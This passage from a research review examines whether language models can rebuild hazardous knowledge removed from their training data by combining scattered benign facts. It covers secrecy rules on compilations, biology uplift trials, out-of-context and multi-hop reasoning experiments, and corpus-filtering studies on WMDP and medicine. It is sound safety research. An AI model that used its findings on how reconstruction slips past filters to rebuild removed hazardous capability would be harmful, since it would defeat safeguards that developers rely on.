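The government's argument in court has a counterpart in the ordinary rules on secrecy. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. An earlier order had the same wording, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

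By adopting this rule, officials effectively admitted that reviewing items one at a time can fail to protect a secret, even when every individual judgement is correct. A document-level filter also reviews items one at a time, so it could fail in the same way.

The rule is a weak remedy, however, because classifying a compilation leaves the individual items public, and anyone with enough patience can compile them again.

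*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy policy first published in similar form in 1992, opposes the rule for this reason. It relies on what some classifiers call the keystone principle, that a secret must never be divided into parts that are all unclassified. If the assembled pieces of a jigsaw show a secret picture, at least one piece should have been secret from the start. This is the same solution as the hitting set in the previous section, and it has the same drawback.

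The chapter also argues that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing any number of them together does none either. This argument is less convincing, since the two letters about the lock's first dial are a counterexample.

In some compilations, no single piece makes the whole sensitive. The chapter mentions a hypothetical example in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified. Any cutoff in between, whether 23 silos or 499, would be arbitrary. A developer who tried to limit how many benign components stay in a corpus would have to draw a similarly arbitrary line.

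The chapter makes an exception for compilers who add something of substance, such as expert judgement about what to include. Unlike a clerk compiling an address directory, Morland had to work out which facts mattered. This exception is relevant to language models because a capable model can supply some of that judgement itself.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Secrecy makes both weapons cases hard to check. An example from medicine is easier to check because its sources are open and other people could test the conclusion.

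Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Swanson noticed one group of papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and another reporting that patients with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two groups hardly cited each other, and he found no paper that drew the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help these patients.

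Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those whose Raynaud's came with another disease. The trial supports the hypothesis reasonably well, although it was small.

Swanson used the same method in 1988 to connect magnesium with migraine through eleven indirect links. In a trial of 81 patients published in 1996, attack frequency fell by 42% with magnesium and 16% with a placebo. Another trial published that year found no benefit from magnesium.

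Swanson's inferences were plausible guesses drawn from the literature, and only a trial could show whether the treatment worked. A good hypothesis still saves a great deal of work because it narrows a long list of possible treatments to one worth testing.

### What written knowledge leaves out

Some capabilities depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and from one another, and cannot fully write down. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

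MacKenzie and Spinardi argued similarly in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons design depends so heavily on judgement passed between colleagues that the ability could fade if one generation of designers retired without training another. Frank also thought most technical people knew that understanding is much harder to transfer than many people assumed after the Second World War, when they believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. The Livermore experiment doesn't contradict these views, since its physicists never had to make anything.

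The best direct evidence on how far a language model can close this gap comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked on five tasks that together stood in for a virology procedure. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

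Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

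The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

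The participants' experience fits the idea of tacit knowledge fairly well. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. But the cell-growing result is a reason not to overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Experts had expected that task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned it without one.

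Some of the failures came from mistakes in written, checkable knowledge rather than a lack of unwritten skill, and later models can correct them. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors of this kind, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Most of the models in the trial dated from before July 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A late-2026 model that detects its own errors, asks for a photograph and plans the next week's work could help much more, or its users could still be held back by the same limits of manual skill. Finding out would require a new trial with more participants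 or easier tasks.

The trial also used ordinary models rather than filtered ones and compared them with the open internet. It therefore measured how much a model adds to what a novice can already find, not whether a model can reconstruct missing knowledge. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a model that has reconstructed the written knowledge may still give a novice little practical help. That would support a claim of low risk, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

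### From people to models

The cases do establish that composition is possible. Swanson's is the clearest, because anyone can read the papers on both sides.

These cases don't show how often such attempts succeed. Livermore ran the experiment with one team. Nobody counted how many people tried to work out the hydrogen bomb and gave up, and Rathjens's students are known only because Morland succeeded where they had failed. Most failed attempts to connect two medical literatures go unpublished. With so many failures missing from the record, even a long list of successes would be little help in estimating how likely the next attempt is to work.

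The time and effort these people needed are a poor guide to what a model would need. Morland spent much of his six months finding and reading sources, whereas a model has already processed its whole corpus in training. The Livermore physicists had advantages that a model answering from training alone lacks, including years of instruction from teachers and months to calculate, notice mistakes and start again. A model might reach the same kind of conclusion in seconds, or it might never reach it. To find out how often models succeed, researchers need to choose the missing conclusion themselves, control which pieces the model sees, and count failures as well as successes.

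## Experiments that plant the clues and withhold the conclusion

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the first direct test of this kind on language models. Concerns about filtering motivated the test, but they used harmless facts they had made up instead of a dangerous one. They wrote thousands of documents that implied these facts without stating them, trained models on the documents, and then asked the models about the facts.

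The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of documents. Most of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### A hidden value and its traces

Each experiment starts from a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. A procedure φ_T uses *z* to generate training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, each carrying a little evidence about it. A second procedure, φ_E, uses *z* to generate test questions that differ in form from the documents. A model can do well on them only if it has learned *z*. None of the documents is in the prompt, so this is out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues call it inductive because the model has to generalise from many observations, whereas the conclusion that Ada and Tomas are cousins follows deductively from three facts.

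They built five tasks on this plan.

| Task | Hidden value | Content of a training document | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real city behind a code such as "City 50337" | The distance or compass direction between the coded city and a known one | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | How biased a coin is | Results of flips | How likely is heads? |
| Functions | The rule behind a nonsense name, such as "add 14" | One input and its output | What does the function compute? |
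| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five rules are in use | Three inputs and outputs for one of the rules, with no name | Which rules were in use? |
| Parity Learning | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |

A model can also be right by luck or because it favors a common answer, such as Paris for an unnamed city. To account for this, the researchers measured a baseline for most questions: how often the same model gave that answer when asked about a different hidden value. A model that had learned the list of 19 functions but not which name belonged to which would score 1 in 19 on this baseline. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning.

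### Five hidden cities

The Locations task is the closest to the filtering problem, because it combines scattered clues with general knowledge the model already has. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each identified by a random five-digit code. Treutlein and colleagues gave the distances from each one to 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not succeed just by naming a nearby city. They added an error of up to 200 km to every distance, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded them to the nearest hundred, so that the figures would not match any the model had memorised.

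The dataset describes the distance and direction between each hidden city and 500 known cities, with five wordings of each, for 5,000 statements per hidden city. Comparisons with the other hidden cities add 45 more, bringing the total to 5,045 per hidden city and 25,225 for all five. About half of the statements give distances and half give compass directions.

No single statement identifies a city. If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to two places, and a third identifies the city, to within the error added to the distances. Someone with a globe could work this out, so the city's identity is derivable knowledge in the strict sense.

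The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models for one pass through the data, with new codes, wordings and ordering for each model. The models estimated distances to far-off cities they had not trained on with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a code stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden city from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. This question takes an extra step, from the city to its country's cooking, and the models made it without writing out any reasoning.

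Two features of the design made the task easier. Every document and question came with a note explaining that a GPS company gives each city its own code, so the models only had to work out which real city was City 50337. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. In earlier attempts with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the clues included distances to nearby Turkish towns. The models could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Expectations from pretraining outweighed the clues, which suggests that a model is more likely to recover a missing conclusion if its pretraining already made that conclusion plausible.

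### Reading the clues in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested in-context learning, giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 clues in its prompt without letting it write out any reasoning. This did worse than fine-tuning on every task, and no better than the baselines on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. Going from 10 clues to 200 made little or no difference. GPT-4o, a later model, did better at Locations with in-context learning, but still worse than fine-tuning.

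The comparison suggests when the inference happens. If a model can't identify the city with 200 clues in its prompt, it is unlikely to be recalling the clues and solving the problem when it answers. The city's identity was probably encoded in the weights during training. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because fine-tuning used far more examples, up to 32,000 relevant ones in Parity Learning, and the researchers did not try to optimize the prompts. They also left open what a model could do with the same clues if it were allowed to reason in writing, which is how people normally use models today.

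### Weak results on complex structures

Results were more mixed on the other tasks. The models could define most of the simple functions, including some with unusual constants such as "add 883", but struggled with rules that both multiply and add. They were also poor at combining two functions they had learned. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though the researchers had trained them on similar questions about other functions. In Mixture of Functions, where no name signalled that there was anything to learn, they beat the baseline but were usually wrong.

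The Coins task shows how much weak evidence a model can accumulate. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were bad at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. Using this difference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

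GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. In Locations it also learned the training data better, with an error of about 180 km instead of 280. In the other three tasks it fitted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered more test questions correctly, so there it was better at drawing the conclusion. OpenAI did not disclose how the two models differed, so outsiders could not attribute the gain to size.

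In 2024 the researchers thought models were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because a real case would need much more complex reasoning than the experiments did. They were judging models that are now several generations old.

### From an observation to its explanation

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a different kind of inference. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three made-up chatbots. Pangolin answers only in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data had 300 descriptions of each chatbot and no examples of their dialogue.

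The researchers then put sample answers in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. To answer, it had to match the behaviour in those answers to a description it had seen only in training. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from the German answers but failed with the other two chatbots, and the vowel-heavy answers made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but the prompt contained examples of the behaviour.

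One success in three is a weak result, and German is a very obvious clue. The experiment is still relevant to filtering because it resembles a common way of using a model, in which a user describes something odd that happened in the lab and the model connects it to general textbook knowledge.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated why training on distances teaches a model the name of a city. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, by adding a small set of new weights. They used Locations, Functions and two tasks from another study, in which models learn to make risky or safe choices. The added weights pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever text it was reading. Researchers call a fixed push of this kind a steering vector.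 Training a steering vector directly, without fine-tuning any weights, also produced the inference. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports the same for models that learn to describe their own trained behaviour.

They tentatively suggest that the model already represents the concept internally, and that training finds a direction that activates this representation. A model that already knows Tokyo, its food and its country needs only to link the code to Tokyo to apply that knowledge to the code. But the vectors they learned looked quite unlike the obvious one, the difference between the model's activity on the city's real name and on its code.

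If this explanation is right, the models in the Locations task recognized something they already knew well and attached a new label to it. A filter that removes a hazardous subject may remove the concept itself. A model would then have to construct the concept from its parts, which is harder and which these tasks don't test. But filters often remove only details about a concept and leave the concept itself in place.

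In the same study, adding new weights to every layer of Gemma produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on Locations and Functions, but adding them to a single well-chosen layer did produce it with the same data. A researcher who had tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that the model could not make the inference.

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five models that the same mechanism, learning to associate concepts, produces both correct and false inferences from new facts. Whether an inference is correct depends on whether the concepts are causally related. A filtered model may therefore produce both correct and incorrect reconstructions, which a user would have to tell apart.

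### Joining two facts

The cousins example needs a different skill, joining a few definite facts, which researchers study with two-hop questions. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to find the year, which researchers call the bridge, and then use it to find the winner. It can do this silently or write the year down first.

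Real facts make two-hop reasoning hard to test, because a model may have seen the beginning and end of the chain together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions where that might have happened. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided the problem by using invented facts. It used 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts in separate documents and 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The other 243 were used for the test.

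The four models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the single facts almost perfectly. They answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city no higher probability than a random one, so they had not made even a partial inference. Forcing the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help, and neither did rewarding it for finding the bridge between the two facts internally.

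Two changes to the design helped. When both facts were in the same training document, Llama sometimes joined them silently. It also succeeded in about 20% of cases when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, the researchers trained it on a fictional person's favourite programming language and asked who had created that language. Llama could recall the pretraining fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in nearly a third of the cases where it had both facts.

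Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure occurs because the bridge has two roles. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and, separately, to look up a fact when "Hay" appears in a question. The internal representation that works for one role may not work for the other. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads its own answer as new input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tries to align the two representations by adding training examples that map each bridge to itself. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, silent two-hop reasoning can't arise without such examples.

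The same-document result is a problem for document-level filters. Textbooks and review articles put related facts side by side, so ordinary scientific writing contains many of the pairs of facts that models combine most easily.

### How far newer models get without writing

Small models trained from scratch are still very bad at combining facts they have learned separately. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained models of up to 774 million parameters on their biographies. The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added texts that joined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76% in the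 best GPT-2 version, but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that no model with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the prompt contained all the facts.

Models in commercial use do much better. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine unrelated real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of the three-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used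 a workaround that may have let some hidden reasoning through.

The best scores came from adding meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, probably because the extra text lets the model do more computation before it answers. A closed-book test without filler may therefore understate what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning.

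Open-weight models combined facts more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had to recall them from training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained both facts, all three models combined them 100% of the time. When the models had to recall both facts from training, they succeeded in 37% to 64% of cases, although the researchers had checked that they knew each fact. At four hops from memory, they succeeded in 12% of cases or less.

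OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has raised the limit again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately, and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning. One set of questions involves a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version of the question identifies the capital less directly than the one before.

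| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, some of them through fairly obscure facts, and Sol two or three. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 attempts at each, but the gap between the models is too large to be noise. The strongest language models can now join facts silently, although much of the evidence in 2024 suggested that language models couldn't.

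These successes involve Nobel laureates, chemical elements and the Danube, all familiar subjects that pretraining texts discuss in many contexts. Karmim and colleagues saw no improvement for people whose facts never appeared in joined form, and a subject may be more like those people once a filter has removed many of its documents. Llama's 20% with fictional people suggests that the restriction isn't absolute. It is unknown how well a model as strong as Astra would do on a subject filtered in this way.

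### From planted clues to a real corpus

Planted designs are strong because the experimenter knows the conclusion is absent from the training data. No web page identifies City 50337 as Paris, because the researchers drew the number at random. If a model gives the right answer more often than the baselines allow, it must have inferred it. Historical cases and filtered corpora rarely offer such certainty. The tests of newer models also offer less certainty because they use real facts, though probably no one had written about the particular combinations that Subramani made up.

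It is much less clear how often this would happen in ordinary pretraining. In Locations, every training document was a clue, and each hidden city had 5,045 of them in nearly the same format. If the same 5,045 statements were scattered through the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, they would make up about one document in 81,000. A real hazard might have far fewer clues, in different vocabularies, with no shared code linking them. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few clues would be enough. But they point out that the variety of pretraining data could make the inference easier, since a model trained on a fact in many settings may learn it in a more usable form.

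The hidden values were also very simple. Each was a single item, such as a city, a bias or the rule "add 14", that a model can express in a few words. A hazardous capability is more likely to consist of many linked choices, and the results on combined functions give little reason to think GPT-3.5 could have inferred several at once. This limit may not hold for current models, because silent two-hop reasoning has improved a lot since GPT-4.

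### Silent inference and written reasoning

For a deployed model, the ability to combine facts through written reasoning matters more. In the experiment with invented marriages and birthplaces, models that had answered at chance level got most answers right, using the same facts, once they could write down one intermediate name. People usually let current models reason before answering, and someone who wants a dangerous answer has no reason to prevent that.

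Written steps also remove most of the limit on the length of the chain, because the model can answer one easy question at a time. It still has to recall each fact and think of asking for it. If it recalls each fact correctly 97% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it will complete a chain of five facts about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of the difference on broader tasks. It covers 14 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, without written reasoning. The best model could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. Models that can reason in writing handle far longer tasks, and since GPT-4 the length of the tasks they can handle has grown about twice as fast as it has without written reasoning.

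Silent inference still matters when the evidence consists of many weak clues. A model can't write out thousands of noisy distances that it has only partly memorized, so to learn the identity of City 50337 from training alone, it has to infer the answer during training. It can then use the answer in written reasoning like any other fact. A filtered model could therefore start a chain of reasoning from a fact that no document in its corpus contains.

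## Experiments that filter a text corpus and train a model on the rest

With a real corpus, researchers don't plant the clues and can't be certain which conclusions are missing. They can still train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and compare the models' knowledge. Six groups published such experiments between August 2025 and November 2026. Most used small models because every comparison requires training at least two models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters under a computing contract worth $476,000.

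The difference between the two models shows the filter's effect. Any compositional leakage would be part of what the filtered model still knows. If that model does no better than guessing on a sensitive test, it can't have learned much from missed documents or composition. If it does better, the cause could be missed documents, composition or a flaw in the test. These experiments can therefore set an upper limit on leakage but can't measure it.

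### A classifier's score and a model's knowledge

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They gave both models the same number of documents by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. They chose a small fine-tuned language model as the classifier, and it had an F1 score of 0.94 on their synthetic test documents.

The model trained on unfiltered data answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8% (both ±0.4 points). Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing gives 25% and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. The other two-thirds of the above-chance score remained, even though the filter's classifier had looked nearly perfect. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry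 and biology.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had the highest F1 score of any classifier on the test documents, 0.96. Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so it was used as a second check, which slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions. The filter with this check was the worst of the three tried on real data.

Their explanation is that real documents differ from the test documents. They made the harmful test documents by having a version of Claude without safety training answer WMDP questions, and the harmless ones by having Claude answer chemistry and biology exam questions. Distinguishing these two sets of tidy answers is probably much easier than spotting a hazardous passage in a forum thread or a badly scanned thesis. They also suggest that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from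 examples.

The order of the steps may also have contributed. If the second step reviewed only documents that the first had flagged, it could clear some of them but could not find any that the first had missed. That would explain a weaker filter, but not why a model trained on the filtered data did better than one trained with no filter. That difference may be noise.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision but not of good recall, because measuring recall requires checking the documents the classifier didn't flag.

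An F1 score counts every document equally, but a model can learn much more from some documents than from others. A classifier could catch 95 of 100 hazardous documents and miss the five clearest explanations. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the classifier used to filter whole documents had an F1 score of 0.94 and the one used to filter individual tokens had 0.89, but the token filter removed far more of the unwanted capability. The two scores count different things, so comparing them could not have predicted this result.

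Scores are more useful for comparing classifiers of the same kind. When Rathi and Radford set several token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of the text, the more accurate ones made better filters. A developer can reasonably use F1 to choose between similar classifiers, but it doesn't show how much a model will learn from the text the chosen one lets through.

It's also impossible to tell where the filtered model's remaining 5.8 points above chance came from. Even the unfiltered model was weak, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the filtered model could have reached 30.8% through test-taking habits alone. Identifying the source more reliably would require a test that is harder to game and a more knowledgeable starting model.

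### Near chance on one test and above it on another

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final stage used 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and more instruction-following examples. The strictest filter, which used only a word list, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. To make up the difference, they trained the model on some of the remaining documents twice. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged by the word list and restored those it classified as harmless.

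The table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and of all four combinations. The multiple-choice column uses the "robust" version of the biology test. The last column uses the cloze version, which never shows the model the options together. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
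| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% |

The cloze test has 1,076 questions, so random guessing could score about 2.6 percentage points above or below chance by luck. None of the four filtered models can be distinguished from random guessing on this test. On the multiple-choice test, all four clearly do better than guessing, and their lead over chance is between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's.

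There is good reason to trust the cloze result more, because answer options give clues. The robust version of the test still contains some of these clues, since it kept questions that only two of the three test models could guess.

But the cloze test is also harder and can miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the cloze test. A model that can pick out the right answer but not produce it will score poorly on a cloze test, yet it can still help a user who has already narrowed the possibilities to a few.

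Shallow composition of benign facts could also raise the multiple-choice score. A model that has learned ordinary cell biology can rule out options that contradict it, and so reach an answer that was absent from its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues ruled out unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format as the only reason the filtered models did badly. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them stayed the same.

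The strictest filter lowered the score from 73% to 49% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This result is less expected, because removing biology texts should have made little difference if answering these questions took no biology. Guessing well from the options evidently takes some knowledge of the subject, which makes it hard to separate shortcuts from knowledge.

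The table also gives weak evidence that the remaining multiple-choice score comes mainly from shortcuts or benign knowledge rather than from hazardous documents that the filters missed. The strictest filter removed nearly twice as many documents in the final stage as the version with the classifier, but it didn't lower the score further, as it should have if missed documents were the main source. However, the differences between the four filters are within sampling error, and each row is a single training run.

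The word list removed a lot of harmless biology along with the hazardous material. A term qualified if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in the hazardous ones, and the list included "bioinformatics" and the names of common laboratory supplies. A model could score low after such a filter partly because it had lost benign components as well as hazardous documents, so a more precise filter might leave more capability behind. The version that used the classifier in both stages partly addresses this concern, because it returned many of the flagged documents to the training data and its model still scored only 25.7% on the cloze test.

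In a summary for EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little removing so much text hurt the models in other areas. They came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The filtered models also resisted further training on the removed subject better than models with safeguards added after training, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

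### A passage in the prompt and wrong facts in the data

On the 1,000 questions drawn from biology abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remains because the best answers draw on both the abstract and what the model already knows.

This result can worry a developer, but it is limited evidence about composition. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial to answer with the abstract at hand. A model can answer them by finding a statement in one passage, without joining several passages as composition requires. The result does show that the filtered models still had enough vocabulary and reading skill, both of which composition would need, to use a technical text on the missing subject.

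The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with radical changes that repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training, expecting this to make the models even more ignorant, but it often raised their scores.

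O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, and they reason that incorrect information should not be able to teach a model correct facts. They suspect that the papers made the models more attuned to biology in general and so better at exploiting the test's weaknesses. If so, a model can gain a few points on this test without gaining any hazardous knowledge, and a score slightly above chance is poor evidence of leakage.

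Another possible reading is that benign background in the papers helped the models work out some answers properly. A paper with a false conclusion may still contain a lot of true background, such as which terms belong together and what a method is for. The experiment can't distinguish between the two readings because nobody checked which true statements survived the rewriting.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

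The strongest evidence against large leakage comes from Rathi and Radford. They could not afford to train models big enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they studied medicine, a harmless subject that small models can learn to some degree. They removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages, kept the biology, and trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

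The researchers compared two kinds of filter. One discarded whole documents that a classifier labeled medical. The other kept every document but replaced its medical words and phrases with a placeholder, and the model was not trained to predict them.

They measured each model's loss on medical papers, which is how badly it predicts the next token, and worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 30 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model after document filtering, and more than 7,000 times as much after token filtering.

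The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not lower their scores in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were judged correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer from a token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

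After token filtering, models showed hardly any sign of reconstructing medicine from biology. Medicine depends heavily on biology, so one would expect to see reconstruction here if models readily rebuilt missing subjects from related ones.

The gap between the two filters also suggests that most of the medical knowledge left after document filtering came from medical passages in documents that the filter kept, such as a mention of a foodborne illness in an article on farming. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% of the documents more than a tenth of the text was medical, but the document classifier flagged just 18%. Removing these passages increased the slowdown more than 200-fold. Composition can account for at most the small amount of capability that remained after that.

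Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones at every step from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models are generally better at combining facts, so if doing so were an important source of medical knowledge, the gap should have started to narrow.

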